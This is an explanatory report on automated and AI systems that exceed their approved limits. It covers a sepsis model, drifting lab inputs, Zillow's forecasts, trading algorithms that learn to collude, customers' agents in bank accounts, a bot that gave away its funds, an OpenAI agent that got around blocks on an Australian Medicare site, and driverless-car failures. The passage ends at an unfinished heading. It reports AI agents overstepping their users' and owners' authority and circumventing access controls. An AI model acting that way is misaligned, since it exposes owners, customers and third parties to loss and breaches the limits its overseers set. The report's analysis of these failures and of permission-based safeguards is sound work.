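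Version 2 is better than the original, but a hospital can't tell from a study done elsewhere how well it will work on its own wards. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using it and more than 100 still using the original.

### A breach or an unmet claim

It is not clear that the model in the 2021 study had left any approved conditions, although the result is often described as a failure of a deployed model. Nobody had shown that it once worked well at Michigan and then declined. The model would have relied on signs of doctors' suspicion from the start, and Epic's method of dating sepsis would have hidden this. The evidence is consistent with the model never having met its advertised accuracy at these hospitals, at least by the standard that mattered to clinicians.

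Dataset shift may still have contributed. Epic had fitted the model to other hospitals' patients several years earlier. In the 2026 comparison, the original version reached 0.84 at one health system, slightly above the range Epic had advertised, so Epic's claim may have been roughly true only in some places.

Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83 described past performance and set no minimum. If Michigan had required at least 0.75 to keep using the model, 0.63 would have been a breach from the first day, and a test on its own patients before launch could have found it. The pandemic alerts are a stronger example of a model being used outside the conditions it was built for, but they would be a breach only if the hospital had set a maximum for alerts.

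### A new blood-test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a machine-learning model to estimate which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care in the coming year. Nurses use the estimates to decide whom to contact first. The model takes 48 inputs for each patient, including the latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when tissue is damaged. Clalit trained the model on data from 2018 and tested it on data from 2019.

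In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH testing kit, which changed patients' readings even though their health had not changed. Because the model used each patient's most recent result, the new readings arrived gradually, as people came in for their next blood test. Clalit was monitoring the model's inputs, and in mid-2023 its system detected a shift in the distribution of LDH values. Investigators then traced the shift to the kit.

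A new test kit changes both the distribution of inputs, P(X), and the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X). If the new kit reads 10% higher than the old one, a result of 220 means what 200 used to mean, and the model will treat a healthy patient as slightly less healthy. Correcting the readings fixes both changes without retraining the model.

The team estimated the effect by rerunning the model on past data at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the kit. After 18 months without a correction, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than one point. Noori and colleagues suggest that even small drifts like this could become clinically meaningful, but these errors are modest. Most patients with a true risk of 20% would still have had a score between 19.9% and 20.1%. The simulation does not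 show how many patients would have moved up or down the nurses' list. LDH was also not among the model's most influential inputs, and the same change in a more influential test could have had a larger effect.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes directly from owners through a programme called Zillow Offers, renovated them and resold them. This kind of business depends on forecasting what a house will sell for several months later. If Zillow expected to sell a house for $400,000 and to spend $30,000 on repairs, fees and other costs, it could pay up to $370,000 without losing money. If it paid that much and the house sold for $380,000, 5% below the forecast, it would lose $20,000.

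House prices had risen steeply during the pandemic. A buyer who relies on a forecast that assumes the rise will continue will overpay if growth slows, even if prices never fall. This would be a change in P(Y|X), since the same house would sell for less than its features had implied a few months before.

Zillow bought homes throughout the third quarter of 2021, acquiring 9,680 and selling 3,032. It lost about $304 million on its home-buying programme that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for (Michigan Public, 2021). In October the company stopped signing new contracts, but it blamed a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later, on 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme. Its chief executive,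 Rich Barton, said the unpredictability in forecasting home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company planned to cut a quarter of its staff and still had about 7,000 homes to sell.

Sales figures gave little warning of the risk, which lay in the thousands of houses the company had bought and not yet sold. The programme's revenue, which counts only houses sold, was $1.17 billion in the same quarter, up 531% on the year before, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

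The loss was a forecasting failure, but the figures don't show how much of it came from a model, from managers' decisions about how aggressively to bid, or from delays that left homes unsold for longer. They also don't show whether Zillow exceeded any of its own limits, such as a maximum gap between forecast and sale prices or a cap on the value of unsold homes.

### Why each case needed a different check

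At Clalit, Zillow and Epic's customers, the software or the people using it could keep producing plausible numbers that no longer meant what users thought. A different check could have exposed the problem in each case. Clalit found its shift within months because it monitored the inputs, which it could do without waiting for anyone to go into hospital. The same monitoring would probably have missed the original weakness in Epic's model, since the inputs at Michigan need not have changed. Finding that weakness required testing the model against local patients' outcomes before the alerts went live, using only predictions made early enough to help.

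Zillow could easily check its forecasts against sale prices, but only after it had already bought the homes. It bought more than three homes for each one it sold that quarter. A limit on unsold homes would have capped the number of purchases that depended on forecasts not yet checked against sale prices, though it would not have improved the forecasts.

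## When trading algorithms and AI agents act beyond their authority

A system can also do something nobody authorised while running its approved version in familiar conditions. A trading algorithm that learns from its profits may settle on a strategy its owner never chose. An agent acting for a customer may use its access to do something the customer didn't request. In both cases, people gave the software a goal and left it to work out the steps.

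### How trading algorithms can learn to collude

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose the actions that have brought the highest rewards. For a trading algorithm, the reward is usually profit. The owner specifies the reward but not the strategy, and may not know what strategy the algorithm has learned. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 report that a poorly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, according to the personal finance website Finder.

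Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to test whether trading algorithms would learn to collude when each learned only from its own profits. They define collusion by behaviour, not intent. Traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, and if any one of them could earn even more in the short run by defecting at the others' expense.

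In each round of the simulation, a new asset goes on sale and pays out at the end of the round. Two algorithms know the payout in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news about the payout, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the algorithms and the noise traders, but can't tell whose orders are whose. Dou and colleagues suggest options and futures that are about to expire as a real-world counterpart.

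This made-up example uses the paper's formulas for two traders and leaves out the noise traders. The asset usually pays $100, but this time it will pay $112, and both algorithms have that information. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| Shares bought | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B buy 400 each | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| A and B buy 300 each | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
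| A buys 400, B buys 300 | $107 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

Two competing traders buy 400 shares each, because neither can gain by changing only its own order. If they formed a cartel and set their orders together, they would buy 300 each. The cartel would be fragile, because either member could make an extra $200 in a round by going back to 400.

The algorithms in the experiment used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's payout and the current payout. After each round, the algorithm updates one entry:

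New estimate = 99% × old estimate + 1% × (profit this round + 95% × best estimate for the next situation)

The 95% makes future profits count slightly less than present ones. If the old estimate is 30,000 and the part in brackets comes to 32,000, the new estimate is 30,020. At first the algorithm chooses most orders at random, which lets it try everything. Over millions of rounds it increasingly chooses whichever order has the highest estimate.

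The two algorithms could not communicate, and neither had information about who else was trading. They still learned to collude by one of two mechanisms, depending mainly on how much the price revealed about their orders.

### Collusion through the price

When noise trading is light and many investors ignore the news, the price shows fairly clearly how much the algorithms bought. In the example, a price of $106 for an asset that pays $112 means both algorithms held back, while $108 means both competed. Because the last price is part of the situation, the algorithm can learn a different order for each case.

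During the random phase, large orders earn the most because the other algorithm's random orders are often small. Both algorithms therefore begin to place large orders regularly, and the profit on these orders falls to the competitive level. They still occasionally try other orders, and after a moderate price move, smaller orders turn out to earn more. Two small orders then produce another moderate price move, which recreates the situation and reinforces the pattern. But after a big price move, large orders still have the highest estimated profit, so both algorithms go back to competing for a while.

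In what economists call a price-trigger strategy, members of a cartel limit competition as long as the price stays in the expected range and punish suspected cheating by competing hard. Each algorithm picks the action with the highest number in its table for the current situation. Together these choices have the same effect, although the algorithms contain no rule about cheating or punishment.

Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained algorithm to place a larger order for a single round. Its profit rose and the other's fell, but in the next round both placed larger orders and earned less than usual. They also disturbed the price with unexpected noise trades. A disturbance equal to 0.25% of an algorithm's usual order had no effect on later trading, while disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similar bursts of competition. When the researchers removed the last price from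 the information the algorithms received, the extra profit disappeared. This is the best evidence that the algorithms depended on the price to restrain each other's trading.

The researchers measured collusion as a share of what a perfect cartel would gain:

Share of the cartel's gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With light noise trading, the average share was about 0.75. In the example, that would mean a profit of $1,750, three quarters of the way from $1,600 to $1,800. The simulated profits were about 10% above the competitive level, a modest gain, though a perfect cartel of two would gain only 12.5% in the example.

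### Collusion through bad luck

When noise trading is heavy, an algorithm can infer little from the price about what the other algorithm did, so a price trigger can't work. The algorithms still place small orders because of a flaw in how they learn.

If noise traders in the example buy 1,000 shares, they raise the price by another $10. Algorithms that have bought 400 shares each then pay $118 a share for an asset worth $112 and lose $2,400 each. If they have bought 300 each, they lose $1,200 each. When noise traders sell 1,000 shares instead, each algorithm makes $5,600 with the larger order and $4,800 with the smaller one. Larger orders therefore increase both the losses from bad luck and the gains from good luck.

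Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck on the estimates in the algorithm's table. If bad luck causes heavy losses on a large order, the algorithm's estimate for that order becomes too low, so it stops choosing the order and never collects the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky gain makes the estimate too high, but the algorithm keeps choosing that order, and more typical results bring the estimate back down. Luck affects large orders the most, so the algorithm is most likely to stop choosing them permanently.

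Each algorithm would earn more by trading more aggressively, but because both make the mistake of trading too cautiously, both earn higher profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one algorithm to place a larger order under heavy noise trading, the other did not react, and the first returned to its old order in the next round. The same mechanism appeared at every level of noise trading when few investors ignored the news.

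More noise weakens collusion that works through the price but strengthens collusion that results from bad luck, so the extra profits from collusion were highest when noise was very low or very high. In both cases, collusion made prices less accurate and made it harder for others to trade without moving the price.

Algorithms that set prices for other traders can show a similar flaw. In a 2026 *Review of Financial Studies* paper by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, these algorithms stopped exploring too soon and settled on uncompetitive prices, according to Colliard in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*.

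### Whether this would happen in a real market

The evidence for collusion by trading algorithms is experimental, and the biggest doubt is about training time. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion simulated rounds to settle down. At one round per second of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. Hao Yang, a finance researcher who commented on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* at a workshop, asked whether firms really train algorithms for that long before using them. In slides with the same title, Yang (2025) added that market conditions probably change too much from one period to the next, and that firms may not have enough observations to train on.

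Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train algorithms in simulated markets first, where millions of rounds take little time. Their experiments took up to six hours each on a cluster of 400 processor cores. Newer methods may also need less training. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 study by Frick in which a more modern method reached prices above the competitive level much faster than Q-learning. That study concerned firms setting prices for products, so it doesn't show that trading algorithms would collude as quickly.

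Faster training answers only part of the objection. In the experiment, the two algorithms trained against each other from the start. Competing hedge funds would normally train theirs separately, each in its own market simulation, so the algorithms would first trade against each other in the live market. Collusion through the price seems less likely after separate training, because it requires each algorithm to adapt to how the other responds. Collusion through bad luck could arise more easily, since it requires only that both algorithms have stopped placing large orders.

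The simulated market also had just two informed traders, and adding more reduced the collusion. But giving the algorithms a longer history of prices strengthened collusion through the price, so the simple design did not exaggerate the problem in every respect. As of July 2025, Dou and colleagues listed the working paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*. He argues that collusion means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues state in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection does not affect the measured profits, but it matters for whether the conduct breaches any limit. Dou and colleagues also point out that competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, so this kind of trading largely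 falls outside current enforcement.

A firm's ordinary limits would not catch collusion either. An algorithm that has learned to collude places smaller orders and makes more money, so it is less likely to reach a cap on its orders, positions or losses. To a risk manager, it would look like a cautious strategy that was doing well. The experiment's most informative tests involved interfering with one trader and watching the other. A firm could do this in a simulator but would find it much harder in a live market, where it can't control its rivals' orders. Even in a simulator, the test would miss collusion that arose through bad luck, because in that case the other algorithm doesn't react.

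### Agents that trade alike

Trading agents could also move a market without learning to collude, by herding, which means doing the same thing at the same time. Suppose 20 funds use agents built on the same language model, and each agent is allowed to sell up to $50 million of shares a day. If one headline leads all of them to sell, up to $1 billion of shares could reach the market within minutes. Every agent would be within its limit, so no fund would see a breach on its own screens.

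Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra that AI agents responding in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers could amplify price swings when markets are under stress. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding. The three are also considering market-wide kill switches, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*.

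Breeden said this research was under way. She also said that firms currently use autonomous AI for lower-risk work, such as research, but that this could change quickly. For now, herding by AI trading agents is a plausible scenario.

### From an instruction to an action

An agent built on a language model can exceed its authority even if it does not learn from rewards as it works. This can happen within a single task, after a person gives an instruction and before another computer carries out the result.

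Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant to pay this month's electricity bill. The assistant's software sends the request and its standing instructions to the model. The model then writes a plan, which might be to find the bill, check the balance and make the payment.

The agent needs credentials to reach the bank account. These might be the customer's username and password, or an access token, which is a code that lets a particular app take specific actions.

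The language model can move money only by writing a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as a transfer of $120 to the electricity company. Ordinary software attaches the credentials and sends the request to the bank, which checks the credentials and makes the payment. The software then returns the result to the model, which writes the next step.

The bank receives only the model's payment request, so it doesn't know what the customer asked for. If the customer asked to pay $120 and the model wrote $1,200, the bank still receives a valid request.

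### Limits in prompts and limits in permissions

The customer might tell the assistant never to pay more than $200 without asking. This puts the limit in the prompt, the text the model works from. The limit makes a larger payment less likely, but the prompt can't block a tool call for $1,200 if the model writes one. The model might do so because it misreads the bill, loses track of the instruction during a long task, or follows hidden text that a fraudster has placed on a web page.

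The software that carries out a model's request enforces permission limits outside the model. If the bank allows the assistant's token to make payments of up to $200, it will reject a request for $1,200, whatever caused the mistake. The bank doesn't need any information about the prompt.

Limiting what an AI agent can do is hard when a customer shares a password with it, because the agent then appears to the bank as the customer and can do almost anything the customer can. A token can instead let the agent read balances but not make payments, and the customer can cancel it without changing the password. In an opinion column in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, the technology specialist Francis Fong argues that banks will keep treating outside agents as potential threats until such tokens replace shared passwords.

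The connection between an agent and a bank does not impose these limits automatically. The US broker Charles Schwab is developing a way for outside agents to read account balances without moving money. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the read-only restriction would come from Schwab's permissions, not from the protocol.

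Permissions leave gaps too. A limit on the size of each payment doesn't stop an agent from repeating a payment or paying the wrong company, just as a trading firm's limit on order size doesn't stop an algorithm from repeating an order. Some instructions are difficult to turn into permissions. A customer who asks for "a flight at a sensible time" can set a maximum price in the payment system, but the agent still has to work out from the prompt what "sensible" means.

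Companies that let retail customers use trading agents differ in what they limit. Finder compared the published terms of five platforms and found that Coinbase keeps an agent's money in a separate sub-account and lets the customer cap its capital, limit its trade sizes and restrict which assets it may buy. Robinhood also requires a separately funded account, so an agent can't spend the customer's other savings. It notifies the customer of each trade, which helps with detection but comes too late to prevent the trade. Webull connects agents directly to the main account, and its terms don't mention a separate one. On all five platforms, the customer bears the risk of a bad investment decision.

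### The bot that sent away its holdings

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger on the social network X all its cryptocurrency, worth about $250,000, instead of a small tip. An OpenAI employee had built the bot a few days earlier, told it to "make no mistakes" and given it $50,000.

The limit was an instruction in the bot's prompt, and it was a poor one because it didn't specify which payments would count as mistakes. A more precise instruction, such as a maximum tip of $100, might have helped, but the model could still have written the wrong amount. A $100 payment limit in the software that controlled the bot's funds would have blocked the transfer.

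Finder notes that the platforms' safeguards would not have helped, because the bot was not a customer of any of them and the transfer happened before anyone could react. Speed is a problem for alerts and for people checking an activity log, but not for a cap, which works before the money leaves.

The evidence for this case is limited. The reported value of the transfer comes from the bot's own account, so it is an allegation. The bot's owner bore the loss, and the bot was not working for a financial firm.

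### Customers' agents in US bank accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported that large US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Often, the customer had given an assistant their username and password. Most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

An AI agent can exceed limits set by the bank or by the customer. An agent that logs in with a shared password breaches the bank's rules even if it does exactly what the customer wants. If it does something the customer never requested, it also exceeds the authority the customer gave it. The evidence is much better for breaches of the bank's rules than for breaches of the customer's limits.

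Several banks and brokers have confirmed that they restrict outside agents. Rick Wurster, who heads Schwab, said it was turning away major agents every week, with attempts numbering in the "tens and twenties". JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that outside agents were too risky for clients and the bank. Two unnamed people confirmed to Reuters on 22 October that major banks were blocking agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

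The claim that some agents went beyond their users' instructions comes from Axios alone and rests on unnamed sources. In one example, an agent called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. Axios reporter Madison Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley, which Axios had named among the affected institutions, said it had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms. There is no confirmed report of a customer losing money.

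David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that most of the activity involved customers who had chosen to share their passwords, and that it should not be confused with a cyberattack. He suggested that banks could offer agents read-only access, and said that letting agents make transactions carried a different kind of risk.

The banks themselves noticed the agents, but it is unclear how long the agents had been active by then. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' passwords. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart, or to tell whether an agent is following the customer's wishes. Both accounts could be true. The speed or regularity of activity on its website may show a bank that software is operating an account, but it doesn't show what the customer asked the software to do.

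A record of the customer's instructions would help show when an agent has exceeded them. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer told an agent with what the agent did. A bank that sees only a login and a payment cannot make that comparison, and may learn of a mistake only when the customer complains.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. They make money by lending out deposits that customers leave at low rates, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, makes this point in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, though he also thinks agents should not make transfers unsupervised. The banks' commercial motive is a reason to be careful with anonymous claims from bank officials about what those agents did.

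### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on an Australian government website, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, including what doctors bill and how much people spend on medicines.

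This agent didn't need a password to a private account, and its task concerned information that governments often publish. It breached a limit set by another organisation, which had blocked access to some of its files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "found a way around those blocks". How well a limit outside the model works therefore depends on the software that enforces it.

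Albanese said there was no evidence that the OpenAI agent had reached anyone's personal Medicare information or compromised the wider network. OpenAI said its own review had found no evidence of access to patient records. It acknowledged activity involving several Australian government websites and services while its models were looking for answers, and said the models "took actions we did not intend" (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

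The evidence is stronger here than in the other two cases, because the government announced the breach and the company admitted it. The investigation was still going on when Albanese spoke in September, so there was not yet an official finding about the cause. It was also unclear whether the agent was taking part in a test, as OpenAI's agents were when they hacked Hugging Face in July.

The Australian government did not detect the Medicare breach itself. It received its first notice on 10 September, 84 days later, when OpenAI emailed the public mailbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. OpenAI, which could stop the agent, must have known about the breach before Services Australia, which needed to protect its files. Albanese called the delay unacceptable and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

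The warning then moved slowly through the government. Services Australia reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, on 15 September, five days after the email. Albanese's office heard about it the following weekend, and he announced it on 23 September in New York. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and text messages that also show delays and worries among officials in Canberra.

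## When vehicles and plant controllers leave their operating limits

Software that drives a car or adds chemicals to a water supply repeats a loop of four steps, many times a second in a car and perhaps once a minute in a waterworks. Sensors take readings, the software uses them to estimate what is happening, it decides what to do, and brakes, motors or pumps carry out the decision. An error in the estimate can take the car or plant outside its operating limits even when every part works properly.

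### How a working system leaves its envelope

Suppose a waterworks has to keep chlorine at the customer's tap between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water on the way, so the plant has to add more than it wants to arrive:

Chlorine at the tap = chlorine added − chlorine used up on the way

The plant can't measure in advance how much disinfectant the water will use up, so a learned model estimates it from the river's temperature, flow and cloudiness. If the target is 1 milligram and the model estimates that the water will use up 1.5, the controller adds 2.5. Then a storm washes rotting leaves into the river, and the water uses up 2.2. The model's training data included no such storm, and its estimate stays at 1.5. The pump adds 2.5 as instructed, and customers get 0.3, which is below the limit.

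The thermometer is accurate, the model's estimate is in its normal range, and the pump delivers the amount the controller set. An alarm that detects faulty parts will not go off, because none are faulty. A chlorine sensor at the far end of the network would detect the breach, but the water might take a day to reach it.

Driverless cars use the same loop. Learned models typically recognise objects and predict how they will move, and planning software chooses a path. There is much less time to detect a wrong estimate in a car than in a waterworks.

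### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to the engineer Luu's summary, it then started moving again with her stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She was seriously hurt but survived.

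Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Before the first collision, the taxi's software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It then misclassified the taxi's own collision with her as a side impact, so it responded by pulling over to the outermost lane when the situation called for an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes the decision to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

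Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, because a car that stops in traffic may be hit again. The car pulled over because it had classified the impact as that kind of collision. It would have been safer to require the car to stay still after any collision until its software had accounted for everyone nearby, since that rule would not have depended on classifying the impact correctly.

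Cruise met officials of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next morning. In meetings with regulators, its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the car pulling forward. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing this part clearly or at all, and the staff did not mention it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one of the DMV's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at the first meeting. Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

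Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. That conclusion carries less weight than an official finding. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that both Cruise and GM were the firm's clients and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

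Cruise also commissioned Exponent's report, and the public version is redacted, but its main conclusion is unfavourable to Cruise. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who analysed both reports, says that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut 24% of its workforce.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

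Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, dated 20 August and widely installed by mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of the way while children were still getting on or off.

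According to Waymo, the sensors that detect pedestrians worked throughout, and no collisions occurred. The feature for priority vehicles had been harmless until the new prediction method began giving it wrong estimates, so testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem. Waymo did not say whether the new method was a learned model.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the new release happened on 22 September. Waymo says its own field monitoring identified that event, but its engineers found the cause only in October, while investigating a rise in such cases. They began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. The cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

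Outsiders supplied much of the evidence. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta, where a Waymo car had driven around the front of a school bus and down its far side near children who were getting off. In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses record vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. By 20 November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and asked the company to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf on 24 November whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it had developed a fix. Every Waymo car had already had the fix for a week, so the regulator apparently did not know about it.

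In its filing of 10 December, Waymo attributes 12 police citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. The figure is lower than Austin's partly because not every incident led to a citation, but some violations may also have had another cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. May was three months before the release that Waymo blamed. NHTSA had also judged it likely that similar incidents occurred before the one in Atlanta.

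### Violations after the update

The Austin school district's lawyer complained that five violations had occurred after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. A video from 1 December is stronger evidence. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district's police chief said the video showed a Waymo car passing a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, and that Waymo had refused to suspend its service. By late January 2026, Austin's total had reached at least 23 violations.

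In a later case, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This time a person made the error, so correcting the software's predictions would not have prevented it.

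Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and its safety chief noted that the Austin district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so testing the claim would require each group's violations per school bus encounter, though each illegal pass was a breach whatever the comparison showed.

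On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's 2025 fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA closed its 2025 investigation and replaced it with the query, and the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026.

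Most of the violations came after the fix, so it did not end them, but it may still have made them less frequent. For example, if Waymo cars illegally passed 20 buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three, even though 60% of the incidents came after the fix. Having more cars on the road would also raise the later count.

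On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. It is not clear that the car had exceeded any limit. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a parked vehicle and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at that time of day.

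### Flooded roads and construction zones

Other Waymo incidents show that a car can identify a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. In May 2026 the company recalled software that could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas that month because cars were driving into flooded streets.

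In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because they had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It had already paused freeway rides in several cities to improve the software. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

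The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones. It said these had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. A spokesman said the department had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended paid freeway rides everywhere but kept testing on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

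The ban is stronger evidence than the open federal inquiries into school buses because it is an official finding that a breach recurred. It also shows that fixes to driving software are hard to verify. Construction crews arrange cones, lorries and signs differently every night, so a car can pass a test on last month's layouts and misread a new one.

### AI in power, water and industrial plants

There is much less public evidence on plant control. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies describe many plausible risk scenarios but name no plant where an AI controller has breached a limit. Their detailed example, a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. The agencies were giving advice rather than compiling incidents, so the guidance can't establish whether such a breach has happened.

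One risk is drift in a model of the physical process, as at the waterworks whose river changed after a storm. The agencies add that dangerous conditions are rare and therefore hard to capture in training data. A model may have thousands of hours of data from normal operation and almost none from the dangerous conditions in which a mistake would matter most.

The guidance also warns that AI could lead to safety steps being bypassed, including when an attacker manipulates the model or its data. For example, before lighting a large gas furnace, operators blow air through it to clear any leftover gas. If an AI controller received a false signal that this step was complete, it might go straight to ignition. A separate safety device with its own timer could still prevent ignition, but a device that relied on the same signal would not.

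A plant could exceed its limits even if the model gives the correct instruction, because the instruction could come too late. Suppose a valve has to close within half a second of a pressure surge, and the model takes two seconds to respond. The pressure would pass the limit before the instruction arrived. The agencies note that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of plant equipment, which matter more when AI takes part in control.

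Plant staff could also act on bad information from an AI system that does not control any equipment. A language model might invent a plausible pressure reading, and an operator might open a valve in response, so the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and may forget how to run the equipment by hand.

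### The alarm failure of August 2003

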